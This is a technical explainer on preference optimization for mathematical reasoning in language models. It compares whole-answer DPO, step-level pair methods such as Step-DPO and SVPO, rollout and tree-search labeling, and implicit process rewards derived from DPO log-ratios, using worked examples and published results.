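The columns aren't a fair comparison of DPO and RLVR, because the stages used different data and amounts of compute, and each started from the model the previous stage produced. Ettinger and colleagues did directly compare RLVR after DPO with RLVR straight after fine-tuning, and found larger gains when it followed DPO. Part of DPO's value in this recipe may therefore be that it prepares the model for reinforcement learning.

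The Olmo 3 pairs also differ from those of Pang and colleagues, who sorted the policy's own solutions by their final answers. The Olmo 3 recipe relies on the contrast between answers from Qwen3-32B and worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Lambert credits this idea, the delta learning hypothesis, to a 2025 paper by Geng and colleagues.

Suppose the policy already checks its arithmetic in 80% of its solutions, while the chosen answers include a check 70% of the time and the rejected ones 30%. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers would pull the policy down toward 70%. DPO trains on the difference between the two answers, and since checks are more common in the chosen ones, it pushes the rate above 80%. Pairs can therefore improve a policy that is already better than both the model that wrote the chosen answers and the one that wrote the rejected answers, as long as the habit that separates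 those models is worth strengthening.

Training on whole-answer pairs can reinforce general habits that distinguish a strong reasoner from a weak one, such as checking results or breaking a problem into cases, without locating the faulty step in a solution. Each pair provides only one bit of information, but these habits recur across thousands of problems, so the evidence for them accumulates. A specific error, like the wrong division in the pencil problem, doesn't recur in this way, so averaging over many pairs doesn't help identify it.

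The success of Olmo 3 doesn't fully confirm the hypothesis, because Qwen3-32B is a strong reasoning model and some of the gain may come from imitating it. Tang and colleagues' small-scale experiments also count against the hypothesis. Lambert's explanation is that DPO suits recipes that rely heavily on distillation, where a model has learned from many different teachers and its output distribution is uneven.

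Other developers use DPO in different positions:

- **SmolLM3** went through DPO on reasoning traces after fine-tuning, according to Lambert. Ettinger and colleagues note that the SmolLM recipe had no reinforcement learning stage.
- **Nemotron 3**, from NVIDIA, combined DPO with a loss that classifies single answers as good or bad, in one offline stage. A reward model that writes out its judgments scored the data.
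- **LFM2**, from the company Liquid AI, used a length-normalized DPO on semi-online data, followed by a final pass of RLVR.
- **Apertus 1.5 8B**, an open model from Switzerland, reversed the usual order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists its stages as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a last alignment stage.

### Recipes without a DPO stage

DPO used to be more central. According to Lambert and Timbers (2026), *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 with six rounds of reward modeling, selection of the best samples, fine-tuning and DPO, and no online reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 changed the pattern in January 2025 by making large-scale RLVR the main source of improvement.

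The 2026 recipes in the survey build on reinforcement learning. GLM-5's recipe follows fine-tuning with three stages of reinforcement learning, first for reasoning, then for agent tasks, and then for general use. The recipes for MiMo Flash V2 and DeepSeek V4 train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming (about six for MiMo, more than ten for DeepSeek), then combine them into one model. The survey lists no DPO stage for any of the three, although its summaries are short and could omit a minor one.

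The method for combining specialists is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that field acts as the teacher. At every token, training reduces the divergence between the student's distribution and the teacher's:

$$\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\text{student}}.$$

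Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for its spread. A single reinforcement learning run that mixes mathematics, programming and agent tasks eventually trades one ability off against another. Specialist models are easier to train, and different teams can work on them in parallel. Researchers have also learned how to do on-policy distillation well.

Measuring the divergence between student and teacher at each token also helps with credit assignment. In the pencil problem, suppose the student computes 126 ÷ 7 as 18 with probability 0.6 and as 16 with probability 0.4, while the teacher gives 18 a probability of 0.99 and 16 a probability of 0.01. The divergence at that token is about 1.2. At the earlier multiplication, where both models give 144 a probability near 1, it is close to zero. If the student then writes 16, both models will compute 16 + 5 as 21, so the divergence at the last step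 is also close to zero. Training therefore corrects mainly the division, whereas GRPO with an outcome reward would have penalized all four steps alike.

Distillation passes on a better model's skill in detail, but it works only if that model already exists. The specialists learn their skill through fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

Lambert concludes that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He argues that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models, and that DPO may add less to a cleaner recipe than it did to Olmo 3. This is an experienced developer's judgment rather than a measurement, but the Olmo 3 scores are compatible with it. DPO raised them substantially, and a longer reinforcement learning run then raised them much further. A direct test would train the same model with online DPO and with GRPO, using equal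 compute and the same problems that require long answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same model and problems for both methods but kept the answers short. The Olmo 3 stages had long answers but did not compare the methods under matched conditions.

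## Training on pairs of single steps

Fresh samples make whole-answer pairs more useful, but each label still applies to the entire answer. In a step pair, both candidates continue the same partial solution, and the label applies only to the next step. The DPO loss doesn't need to change. Reliable step labels are hard to get, and researchers have tried using judges, sampled completions, tree search and deliberately planted errors to produce them.

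### What cancels when two answers share a beginning

Let $p$ be a partial solution that both answers begin with, and let $a$ and $b$ be two ways to continue it. Log probabilities add up along an answer, so

$$\log \pi(p, a \mid x) = \log \pi(p \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, p),$$

and likewise for $b$ and for the reference model. DPO subtracts the log-ratio of one answer from that of the other. The log-ratio of $p$ appears in both, so it drops out:

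$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(b \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x, p)} \right).$$

In the pencil problem, $p$ contains the first two steps, which correctly arrive at 126 working pencils. Continuation $a$ is "126 ÷ 7 = 18 new pencils for each class", and $b$ has 16 in place of 18. The two correct steps cancel and contribute nothing to the gradient. The text "126 ÷ 7 =" also cancels because $a$ and $b$ share it, so the first tokens that contribute are the 18 and the 16. The words after the number don't cancel exactly, because they follow different numbers, but the policy gives them a probability close to 1 in both cases, so training hardly changes their probabilities.

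The earlier steps can still change indirectly, since the network uses the same parameters for every step. Likelihood displacement also remains possible. At the first token where the two continuations differ, the policy computes both tokens' probabilities from the same hidden vector, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment with "No" and "Never". Training the policy to prefer "18" to "16" could make both less likely and some third number more likely.

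### Step-DPO

The best-known method of this kind comes from Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*. They set out to spare the sound steps that come before the first mistake in a wrong solution. Given correct steps $s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}$, their loss prefers a correct step $s_k^w$ to the first wrong one, $s_k^l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^w \mid x, s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^w \mid x, s_{1:k-1})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^l \mid x, s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^l \mid x, s_{1:k-1})} \right).$$

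By the cancellation above, this is ordinary DPO on two solutions that share their first $k-1$ steps and stop after step $k$. Lai and colleagues build the pairs as follows:

1. The starting model solves problems with known answers. The prompt ends in "Step 1:", which makes the model number its steps. Only solutions with a wrong final answer go on.
2. A person or GPT-4 reads each wrong solution from the top until the first error. That step becomes the rejected one.
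3. The starting model writes several new continuations from just before the error. The procedure keeps those that reach the known answer and takes the first step of one as the chosen step.

A continuation can reach the right answer through a bad step, so a person or GPT-4 may also check the chosen steps, without having to write any mathematics.

One of their examples asks for the least positive $x$ such that $x + 4609$ leaves a remainder of 2104 when divided by 12. Three correct steps reduce this to finding the remainder of −2505. The rejected fourth step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to reach the correct answer, 3. The rejected method was also sound, because 15 would have led to 3 as well. Steps are much shorter than whole solutions, but two of them can still differ in several ways, so this pair teaches the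 model to prefer one method over another as well as correct arithmetic over wrong.

The chosen steps come from the model itself because its own corrections seem to train it better than another model's. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, Lai and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the wrong steps instead. Accuracy on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.1% with GPT-4's corrections and to 55.8% with the model's own. Lai and colleagues point out that the starting model gives GPT-4's text a much lower probability, and they argue that the gradient fades before the policy learns to write it. The gap is only 35 of the 5,000 test problems, but it is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training works better when the starting model wrote at least one of the answers.

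Lai and colleagues collected about 10,000 pairs and used them to train both some finished models and models they had already fine-tuned on 299,000 worked solutions.

| Starting model | Parameters (billions) | MATH, before (%) | MATH, after (%) | GSM8K, before (%) | GSM8K, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, fine-tuned | 7 | 52.9 | 54.1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned | 7 | 54.8 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
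| Qwen1.5, fine-tuned | 32 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2 mixture of experts, fine-tuned | 57 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 70 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned | 72 | 61.7 | 64.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeekMath-RL | 7 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 72 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |

Among the fine-tuned models, gains on MATH grow from about 1 point at 7 billion parameters to 3 points at 72 billion. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more untapped ability for the method to bring out. Another possible explanation is that a larger model more often finds a correct continuation after an error, which would give better chosen steps. Step pairs still added 1.5 points to DeepSeekMath-RL, which DeepSeek had already trained with GRPO.

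The Step-DPO paper compares step pairs with whole-answer pairs by training models on 5,000 of each. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 went from 54.8% to 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. The largest Qwen2 model went from 61.7% to 62.5% and 64.1%, respectively. Step-DPO therefore scored 0.8 points higher than DPO on the smaller model and 1.6 points higher on the larger one. A single score on this test has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the smaller gap is weak evidence. The smaller model also scored 55.8% in the main experiment with twice as many pairs, so it seems to have quickly learned what it could from this kind of data.

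Results on harder problems were mixed. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter model rose from one correct answer to three, while the instruct version fell from five to four. Both gained about 3 points on Odyssey-MATH, another set of competition problems.

### Where the verdicts on steps come from

A person can find the first error in a solution, but this takes time and mathematical skill. Lai and colleagues could use GPT-4 as a cheap substitute in 2024 because it was better at mathematics than most of the models they trained. A laboratory that trains the strongest model available has no stronger model to find the errors. The third option, scoring steps by the success rate of rollouts, requires a way to check final answers but no judge of individual steps.

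Suppose two candidate steps, A and B, follow the same partial solution. The model completes the solution eight times from each. Six completions succeed after A and one after B, so the estimated success rates are 0.75 and 0.125, and A becomes the chosen step. With $n$ rollouts and a success rate $q$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

which is about 0.15 for A and 0.12 for B. The gap of 0.625 is more than three times its own standard error of 0.19, so this pair is probably labeled correctly.

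Rollouts rank steps less reliably when their success rates are close. If the true rates are 0.75 and 0.65, eight rollouts per step give the right order 57% of the time, the wrong order 24% of the time, and a tie otherwise. If a developer throws out the ties, 29% of the labels are wrong. Making the gap twice its standard error would take about 166 rollouts per step. In practice, rollouts can identify steps that ruin a solution but can't reliably rank steps that are only a little better or worse than each other.

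They also require a lot of generation. Scoring every step of a 40-step chain with eight completions each takes 320 completions. Most start partway through the chain, so the total text equals about 156 whole solutions. With the same amount of generation, GRPO could sample nearly 20 groups of eight solutions.

Rollouts and judges also measure different things. A judge marks a step as wrong if its mathematics is wrong, while a rollout estimate is low if the model tends to fail afterwards, for any reason. Setlur, Garg and colleagues illustrate this in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* with a problem in which four apples and three pears cost \$25, and seven apples and six pears cost \$49. A solution that starts by adding the two equations gets 11 apples and 9 pears for \$74. This is true, but it doesn't isolate either price, and it may lead the model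 to fail. A judge looking for the first error would accept the step, while rollouts could give it a low score. The rollout score is often more useful for training, because the aim is a policy that finishes the problem.

Some later methods combine these sources. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a method for agents that make long sequences of decisions. It intervenes on individual steps to find the ones that caused a failure, then pairs each wrong step with a validated correction. Intervening tests more directly whether a step mattered, but it works only on tasks that the software can rerun from the middle.

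### Pairs from tree search

Independent rollouts waste information because the model writes many completions, but only their final results are used. A search tree also keeps the steps, so each branching point has several continuations of the same partial solution, and any two of them can form a step pair.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, get their pairs from Monte Carlo tree search, the technique that AlphaGo used to choose moves. Their method, SVPO, builds a tree for each problem by repeating four operations:

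- **Selection.** Starting at the problem, the search moves down the tree to a step with no continuations yet. At each branch it favors steps with a high value so far, steps that the model considers probable, and steps that it has seldom tried.
- **Expansion.** The model samples several possible next steps from there.
- **Evaluation.** The model writes one more step. If this completes the solution, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. An unfinished solution scores 0.
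- **Backup.** The search adds this score to the running average of every step on the path. This average is the step's value, $Q$.

After many repetitions, the procedure compares two steps that follow the same partial solution and marks the one with the higher $Q$ as better. It requires known final answers, but neither people nor GPT-4 need to judge the steps.

$Q$ is a rougher measure than a success rate. If the search tries a step ten times and gets three correct endings, one wrong ending and six unfinished attempts, the step's value is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2, although three quarters of the finished solutions were right. Another step with two correct endings, one wrong ending and one unfinished attempt gets 0.25 and ranks higher, although only two thirds of its finished solutions were right. The search also makes most of its attempts from promising steps, so the value of a rejected step often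 rests on few attempts. This saves computation but makes the labels noisy, in much the same way as estimates from eight rollouts.

Chen and colleagues ran the search on 15,000 problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model that could run Python code. They also trained a value head, one extra layer on the policy that predicts the value of a partial solution. The SVPO loss adds two terms to DPO on step pairs. The first trains the value head to rank the better step higher by a margin. The second moves the policy's implicit reward gap between the steps toward the value head's gap. The table includes a version without the second term, which is closer to plain DPO on step pairs.

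| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | GaoKao 2023 (%) | OCW Courses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.7 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 27.5 |
| DPO on whole solutions | 78.9 | 57.1 | 45.4 | 28.3 |
| SVPO without the link to the value head | 80.2 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 32.1 |
| SVPO | 81.7 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 34.2 |

The last two columns show results on tests unlike the training problems, one from Chinese university entrance exams and one from university science courses. Without the link to the value head, the step pairs beat whole-solution DPO by 0.8 to 3.8 points. The link adds another 0.9 to 2.1 points. So roughly half of SVPO's lead over DPO comes from comparing steps instead of whole solutions, and the rest comes from the link, which is a separate addition.

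Chen and colleagues also tested how well the policy's implicit reward ranked step pairs. It ranked the training pairs very accurately but did poorly on pairs from new problems, while the value head was more stable, which may explain why the value head helped. A policy trained with DPO on step pairs can therefore memorize which of two particular steps is better. After training, using the value head to choose among candidate steps during generation raised accuracy on MATH from 59.5% to as much as 67.2%, although the model had to write several candidates for each step.

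Other projects build the tree or use its values differently. "Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning" (Xie and colleagues) also pairs steps with high and low values, but according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, its rewards come from the model's evaluation of its own steps. This removes the need for an outside judge but risks building errors the model doesn't notice into the labels. *TPO* (2024) trains on ranked lists of branches instead of pairs, and adjusts each step's reward by how similar two steps are, which concentrates training on steps that really differ. *CPL* (2024) argues that looking only for the first error explores too little of the space of possible solutions. Its loss also includes an estimate of how much better one step is than the other, so larger differences count for more.

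### Planting the error

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), describes Step-Controlled DPO as a way to create rejected solutions that go wrong at a chosen step. Because the step is chosen in advance, nobody has to search for the error. If the rejected solution copies a correct one up to that step, the shared part cancels and the model trains only on what follows.

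In the pencil problem, a developer could keep the first two steps and get the model to continue badly from the third. The rejected text would then include the faulty division and everything after it, so training would also penalize the correct addition, 16 + 5 = 21. Step-DPO avoids this by ending the rejected text at the first wrong step. Planted errors also have to resemble natural ones, because a model has little to learn from a pair containing a clumsy mistake it already avoids. Step-DPO starts from errors the model made without being prompted to fail.

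### Step pairs as a form of reinforcement learning

DPO on whole answers has the same optimum as RLHF under ideal conditions. Setlur and colleagues prove a related result for step pairs. They start from the advantage $A$ of each step, which is how much the step changes the success rate. In the pencil problem, the advantage was +0.34 for the right division and −0.51 for the wrong one.

Their theorem assumes that the starting model $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ wrote both the partial solutions and the candidate steps, and that the chance of labeling one step as better is $\sigma$ of the difference in advantage. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then the same as the one that maximizes

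$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{sft}}}\left[\, \sum_{i} e^{A(y_{<i},\, y_i)/\beta}\, \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \right],$$

where $y_i$ is now a whole step. This is called advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. It amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own solutions, with a large weight on steps that raise the chance of success and a small one on steps that lower it.

The result is easy to check for a single partial solution. The policy that maximizes this sum gives each next step a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\, e^{A/\beta}$. This is the optimal policy from the derivation of DPO, with the advantage of a step in place of the reward of an answer.

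The starting model gets the division right 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the step objective multiplies the odds of a right division by $e^{8.5}$, or about 4,900, which raises its probability to 99.99%. The optimal policy for whole-answer rewards reached only 96% at the same $\beta$, because it keeps wrong divisions when a second mistake makes the final answer right. The step objective penalizes wrong divisions because the starting model usually does badly after them. Step pairs can therefore train the model away from faulty steps that happen to lead to the right answer, which comparisons of final answers can't do even with unlimited data.

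The equivalence assumes that labels follow $\sigma$ of the advantage difference, but labels in a real dataset don't. A dataset like Lai's always marks the correct step as better, so the DPO loss keeps pushing the two steps apart, as it does with any pair on which all judges agree. The theorem therefore describes the goal of training on step pairs more than the result.

Setlur and colleagues also approximate the theorem in their experiments. They sample a wrong solution and use rollouts to look for the "first pit", the first step after which the model can be expected to fail. The rejected text is the solution up to and including that step. They score each step by the chance that at least one of five completions succeeds. The right division scores almost 1, and the wrong one, from which 5% of completions succeed, scores 0.23. A step from which half of completions succeed scores 0.97, so only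 steps from which the model rarely recovers score low. Estimates of scores near 0 or 1 also vary less from sample to sample.

They tested this on GSM8K and MATH with Llama 2 and DeepSeekMath, both with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote up to 128,000 new problems with solutions. Setlur and colleagues then compared ways of using a given number of problems:

- Fine-tuning on the solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini was the baseline.
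- Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions worked as well as the baseline with twice as many problems.
- Per-step DPO, which also uses the model's wrong solutions, worked as well as the baseline with eight times as many.
- DPO on arbitrary pairs of right and wrong solutions did not beat the baseline, even after tuning $\beta$, and did worse as the number of problems grew. Choosing pairs that differed as much as possible helped somewhat but remained behind per-step DPO.

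The eightfold saving in data corresponds to a more modest gain in accuracy, because the baseline's error fell slowly as data increased. It fell in proportion to about $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. By those curves, eight times the data cuts errors by 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, where an error rate of 58% would become 52%. That six-point gain is still about twice the best gain in Lai's experiments. The saving applies to the number of problems, not to computation, because each wrong solution needs rollouts from many points.

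In a separate experiment, Setlur and colleagues tested whether step labels can correct errors a model has learned. They inserted misleading steps into solutions that still ended in the right answer. Checking final answers could not filter out these solutions, and fine-tuning on them made the model worse. Per-step DPO then improved accuracy by more than 6 points. This supports the theoretical claim about faulty steps that lead to right answers, in a case where the researchers knew which solutions contained them.

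The method depends on accurate rollouts, and these depend on the starting model. Setlur and colleagues showed this with an artificial task in which the model sees a star-shaped graph and must write the path from the center to the end of one arm. Only the first move is difficult, because the model can copy the rest from the description of the graph. Training on step pairs helped greatly when it started from a model fine-tuned for 60 or 200 iterations. After 580 iterations, the model had memorized the first moves of the training graphs, and step pairs did not improve its results on new graphs. Its rollouts still succeeded on the training graphs, so moves that it had only memorized received high scores. Rollouts could be inaccurate for the same reason when a model has trained too many times on the same math problems.

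### Long chains and stale pairs

All of these methods require dividing an answer into steps. Lai and colleagues make the model number its steps, and Chen and colleagues fine-tune theirs to write in a fixed format. Long reasoning traces have no such markers, and any choice of unit has a drawback. If a 10,000-token trace is cut into 50-token pieces, it has 200 steps, and running eight rollouts from each would generate about 8 million tokens to label a single trace. Cutting it into ten pieces of 1,000 tokens reduces that number by a factor of 20, but then each "step" can contain a dozen correct inferences and one mistake, and its label can't separate them, just as a label on a whole answer can't.

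Self-correction is a more serious problem. A reasoning model may write 126 ÷ 7 = 16, check that 7 × 16 is only 112, and go back to correct the error. Lai and colleagues' version of Step-DPO would exclude this chain because it collects only solutions with wrong final answers. If a developer applied the first-error rule to it anyway, the pair would end at the 16, and the model would learn to avoid the error but learn nothing about the check that caught it. The rule would also penalize a wrong guess that the model made deliberately as a test.

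Rollouts have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a mistake that the model later corrects. Suppose the model catches the wrong division 80% of the time and then succeeds as often as after a right one. Its success rate is 0.73 after the wrong division and 0.90 after a right one, and eight rollouts can't reliably separate the two. In Emadi's terms, later steps often repair the fault, so its trace in the outcome fades. The better a model becomes at correcting itself, the less rollouts reveal about which steps were wrong. This is partly appropriate, since a mistake the model reliably repairs does little harm beyond adding some text. But it also makes step pairs less useful for training the models that write the longest chains.

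Step pairs also become outdated as the policy changes. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists among DPO's weaknesses that it can't use new samples from the policy to discover better answers, and this applies just as much to steps. Lai and colleagues trained their smaller models for eight passes over the same 10,000 pairs. After a few passes, the policy may no longer make the errors in those pairs, or even write the partial solutions that lead up to them. Rollout scores become outdated too, because they measure how often an earlier version of the model finished successfully. Refreshing step pairs takes more work than refreshing whole-answer pairs, because it requires repeating the judging, the rollouts or the search, rather than just sampling new solutions and checking their final answers.

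Lai, Chen and Setlur all compared step pairs with DPO on fixed whole-answer pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues later found that this offline DPO gives only about half the improvement on mathematics that online DPO does, where the policy keeps generating new pairs. A step-pair method that beats offline DPO by 1 or 2 points may therefore still do worse than online DPO on whole answers, with a similar amount of generated text.

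Work from 2025 and 2026 continues to find gains over fixed pairs. *GPO* (2025) restates Setlur's theorem for the critical steps of a solution and compares DPO with a version that focuses on those steps. The focused version scored higher in all seven comparisons, by 1 to 7 points. The two largest gains were both from 20% to 26.67%, which would be two more correct answers on a test of 30 problems. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues criticize Step-DPO for ignoring every step except the first wrong one, and train a separate model to score every step.

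Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a different failure, in which the model picks the wrong approach and then carries it out competently. In their method, the model solves each problem with eight strategies, such as working backwards. A judge model scores each whole solution between 0 and 1, so a good solution with one arithmetic slip gets about 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2. The first round of training compares the best strategy with the other seven, and the second compares better and worse attempts at the same strategy. The seven models tested picked the best strategy on 68–78% of problems after training, up from 35–46%, and their accuracy on problems like those in training rose by up to 6.6 points.

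Mohsin and colleagues label the steps for their Step-DPO baseline using rollouts, with eight completions per step, instead of GPT-4. They report that adding step-level training to their own method brings further gains because the two correct different failures. This explanation is plausible, since a first-error rule doesn't penalize a plan that contains no errors but won't reach the answer, and a score for the whole solution doesn't show where an error occurred.

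Long chains of thought have received much less attention. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* mentions one project that generated them, had a language model judge each step, and trained on the results with a step-wise DPO loss. The clearest comparisons of step pairs with whole-answer pairs, by Lai, Chen and Setlur, all come from 2024 and use short worked solutions. They show that step labels help when a solution has a handful of steps and one clear error, but they provide little evidence about whether the labels would help with traces like those of Olmo 3, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens and where a wrong turn may be part of finding the answer.

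## Reading step scores out of a model trained on whole answers

Building step pairs takes a lot of work because every step needs a judge, a set of rollouts or a search. Some researchers argue that this work is unnecessary, since training on whole answers already gives every step a score. The implicit reward of an answer is $\beta$ times a sum of log-ratios, with one term per token. Adding up only the terms that belong to one step gives a score for that step without a judge, rollouts or a search. It is harder to establish whether that score reflects the quality of the step at all.

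### Tokens as actions

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO again, treating each token as a separate decision. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and every token can have its own reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. Judges compare two answers by their total rewards, following the Bradley–Terry model. The derivation, slightly rearranged here, has four steps.

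1. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that the policy can still earn from an unfinished answer, after the KL penalty. It is zero for a finished answer, and the earlier values follow by working backward:

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{(r(s_t,a) + V^*(s_{t+1}))/\beta}.$$

2. This is $\beta \log Z$ from the original derivation, with a token in place of an answer. The optimal policy has the same form as before too:

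$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\, e^{(r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}.$$

3. Taking logarithms gives the score of a single token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

4. Adding up the scores of a whole answer cancels all the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$. That last term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, as $Z(x)$ did, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

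The right-hand side in step 3 is the token's advantage under the optimal policy.

In the pencil problem, suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching 23, and $\beta = 0.1$. Then $V^*$ is 0.942 before the division, 0.989 after the right result (18) and 0.701 after the wrong one (16). The step scores are the changes in $V^*$, +0.047 for writing 18 and −0.242 for writing 16, even though nobody has judged the division itself. The value after the wrong division is still high because $V^*$ is calculated as if the optimal policy writes the rest, and that policy would almost always make the second mistake that brings the answer back to 23.

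These scores are exact only if judges compare total rewards and training finds the optimal policy for those rewards. A theorem in the same paper shows that log-ratios can represent any token rewards, up to shaping terms that don't affect comparisons of whole answers. But Rafailov and colleagues also note that every language model is optimal for *some* token reward, so a badly trained model's log-ratios are also advantages, but for the wrong reward. They say the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

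Their demonstration uses Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. They edited two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The scores were low at both edits, even though the second came after an earlier error, and changed little elsewhere.

The log-ratio corrects for how unlikely "250k" already was under the reference model, so the low score reflects something DPO changed. Still, both errors directly contradict the post, so they can be spotted without the arithmetic needed to catch a faulty division. Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies.

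A second, less direct test used search. If token scores are advantages, searching for the answer with the highest reward is the same as searching for the most probable text under the DPO policy. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries during generation raised the win rate by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse. The scores seem good enough to guide a small search but not a larger one.

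### An outcome model that also scores steps

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, turned the idea into a recipe for scoring reasoning. Their implicit PRM is a reward model trained on whole solutions, with its reward written as $r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The loss can be DPO's or any other that fits this reward to labels. Let $q_t$ be the running sum of the log-ratios up to step $t$, times $\beta$. Then

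$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. The reward of a step is the change in the running sum, $q_t - q_{t-1}$.

The proof factors $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the complete solution, into a ratio for the part already written and a ratio for the rest. Averaging the second ratio over the reference model's continuations gives the sum of $\pi_\theta$ over all continuations, which is 1, so only the ratio for the written part remains.

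This example applies the method to the pencil problem, cut short after the division so that the wrong solution has three steps. The log-ratios in this table are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used.

| Step | Log-ratio (invented) | Running sum × β | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 24 = 144 | +2 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 144 − 18 = 126 | +1 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 126 ÷ 7 = 16 | −5 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

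The running sum drops at the division. To choose among several solutions, Yuan and colleagues rate each one by its lowest step reward, which is −0.25 here. A correct solution with invented log-ratios of +2, +1 and +1 would score +0.05 and be chosen over this one.

The training label applies only to the total, −2. Log-ratios of −1, −1 and 0 would fit it equally well and would assign no penalty to the division. With only eight training solutions per problem, how the total is split among the steps depends on how the network generalizes. The formula for $q_t$ doesn't help determine the split, because it holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the running sum is an exact average of the model's own outcome reward, including any mistakes in that reward.

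Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own solutions to 33,000 mathematics problems. They then used the trained model to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Three different models wrote these solutions, and a single solution from them is right 39% of the time on average.

| Scorer | Training labels | Average accuracy of the chosen solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
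| Math-Shepherd | Steps, from rollouts | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV | Steps, from a trained verifier | 45.7 |
| Implicit PRM with DPO | Pairs of whole solutions | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM with cross-entropy | Single solutions, right or wrong | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM with KTO | Single solutions, right or wrong | 45.7 |

The first two rows are Yuan and colleagues' own versions of existing methods, trained on the same problems. Two public PRMs trained on other data reached 49.1%. Each accuracy in these averages has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the DPO version's lead is modest. The difference in computation is much larger, with Math-Shepherd needing 38.8 times as much as the cross-entropy version because of its rollouts.

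Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second round of training changed the DPO version's average by less than half a point. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because labels produced by rollouts are noisy and a better algorithm might use them better.

Training on whole answers can put useful information into a model's log-ratios while making the model worse at writing solutions. Used as a policy, the starting model solved 45.2% of the same problems, and DPO training cut this to 25.8%. The KTO-trained model was the weakest scorer of the implicit PRMs, but the only one that improved as a policy, to 46.6%.

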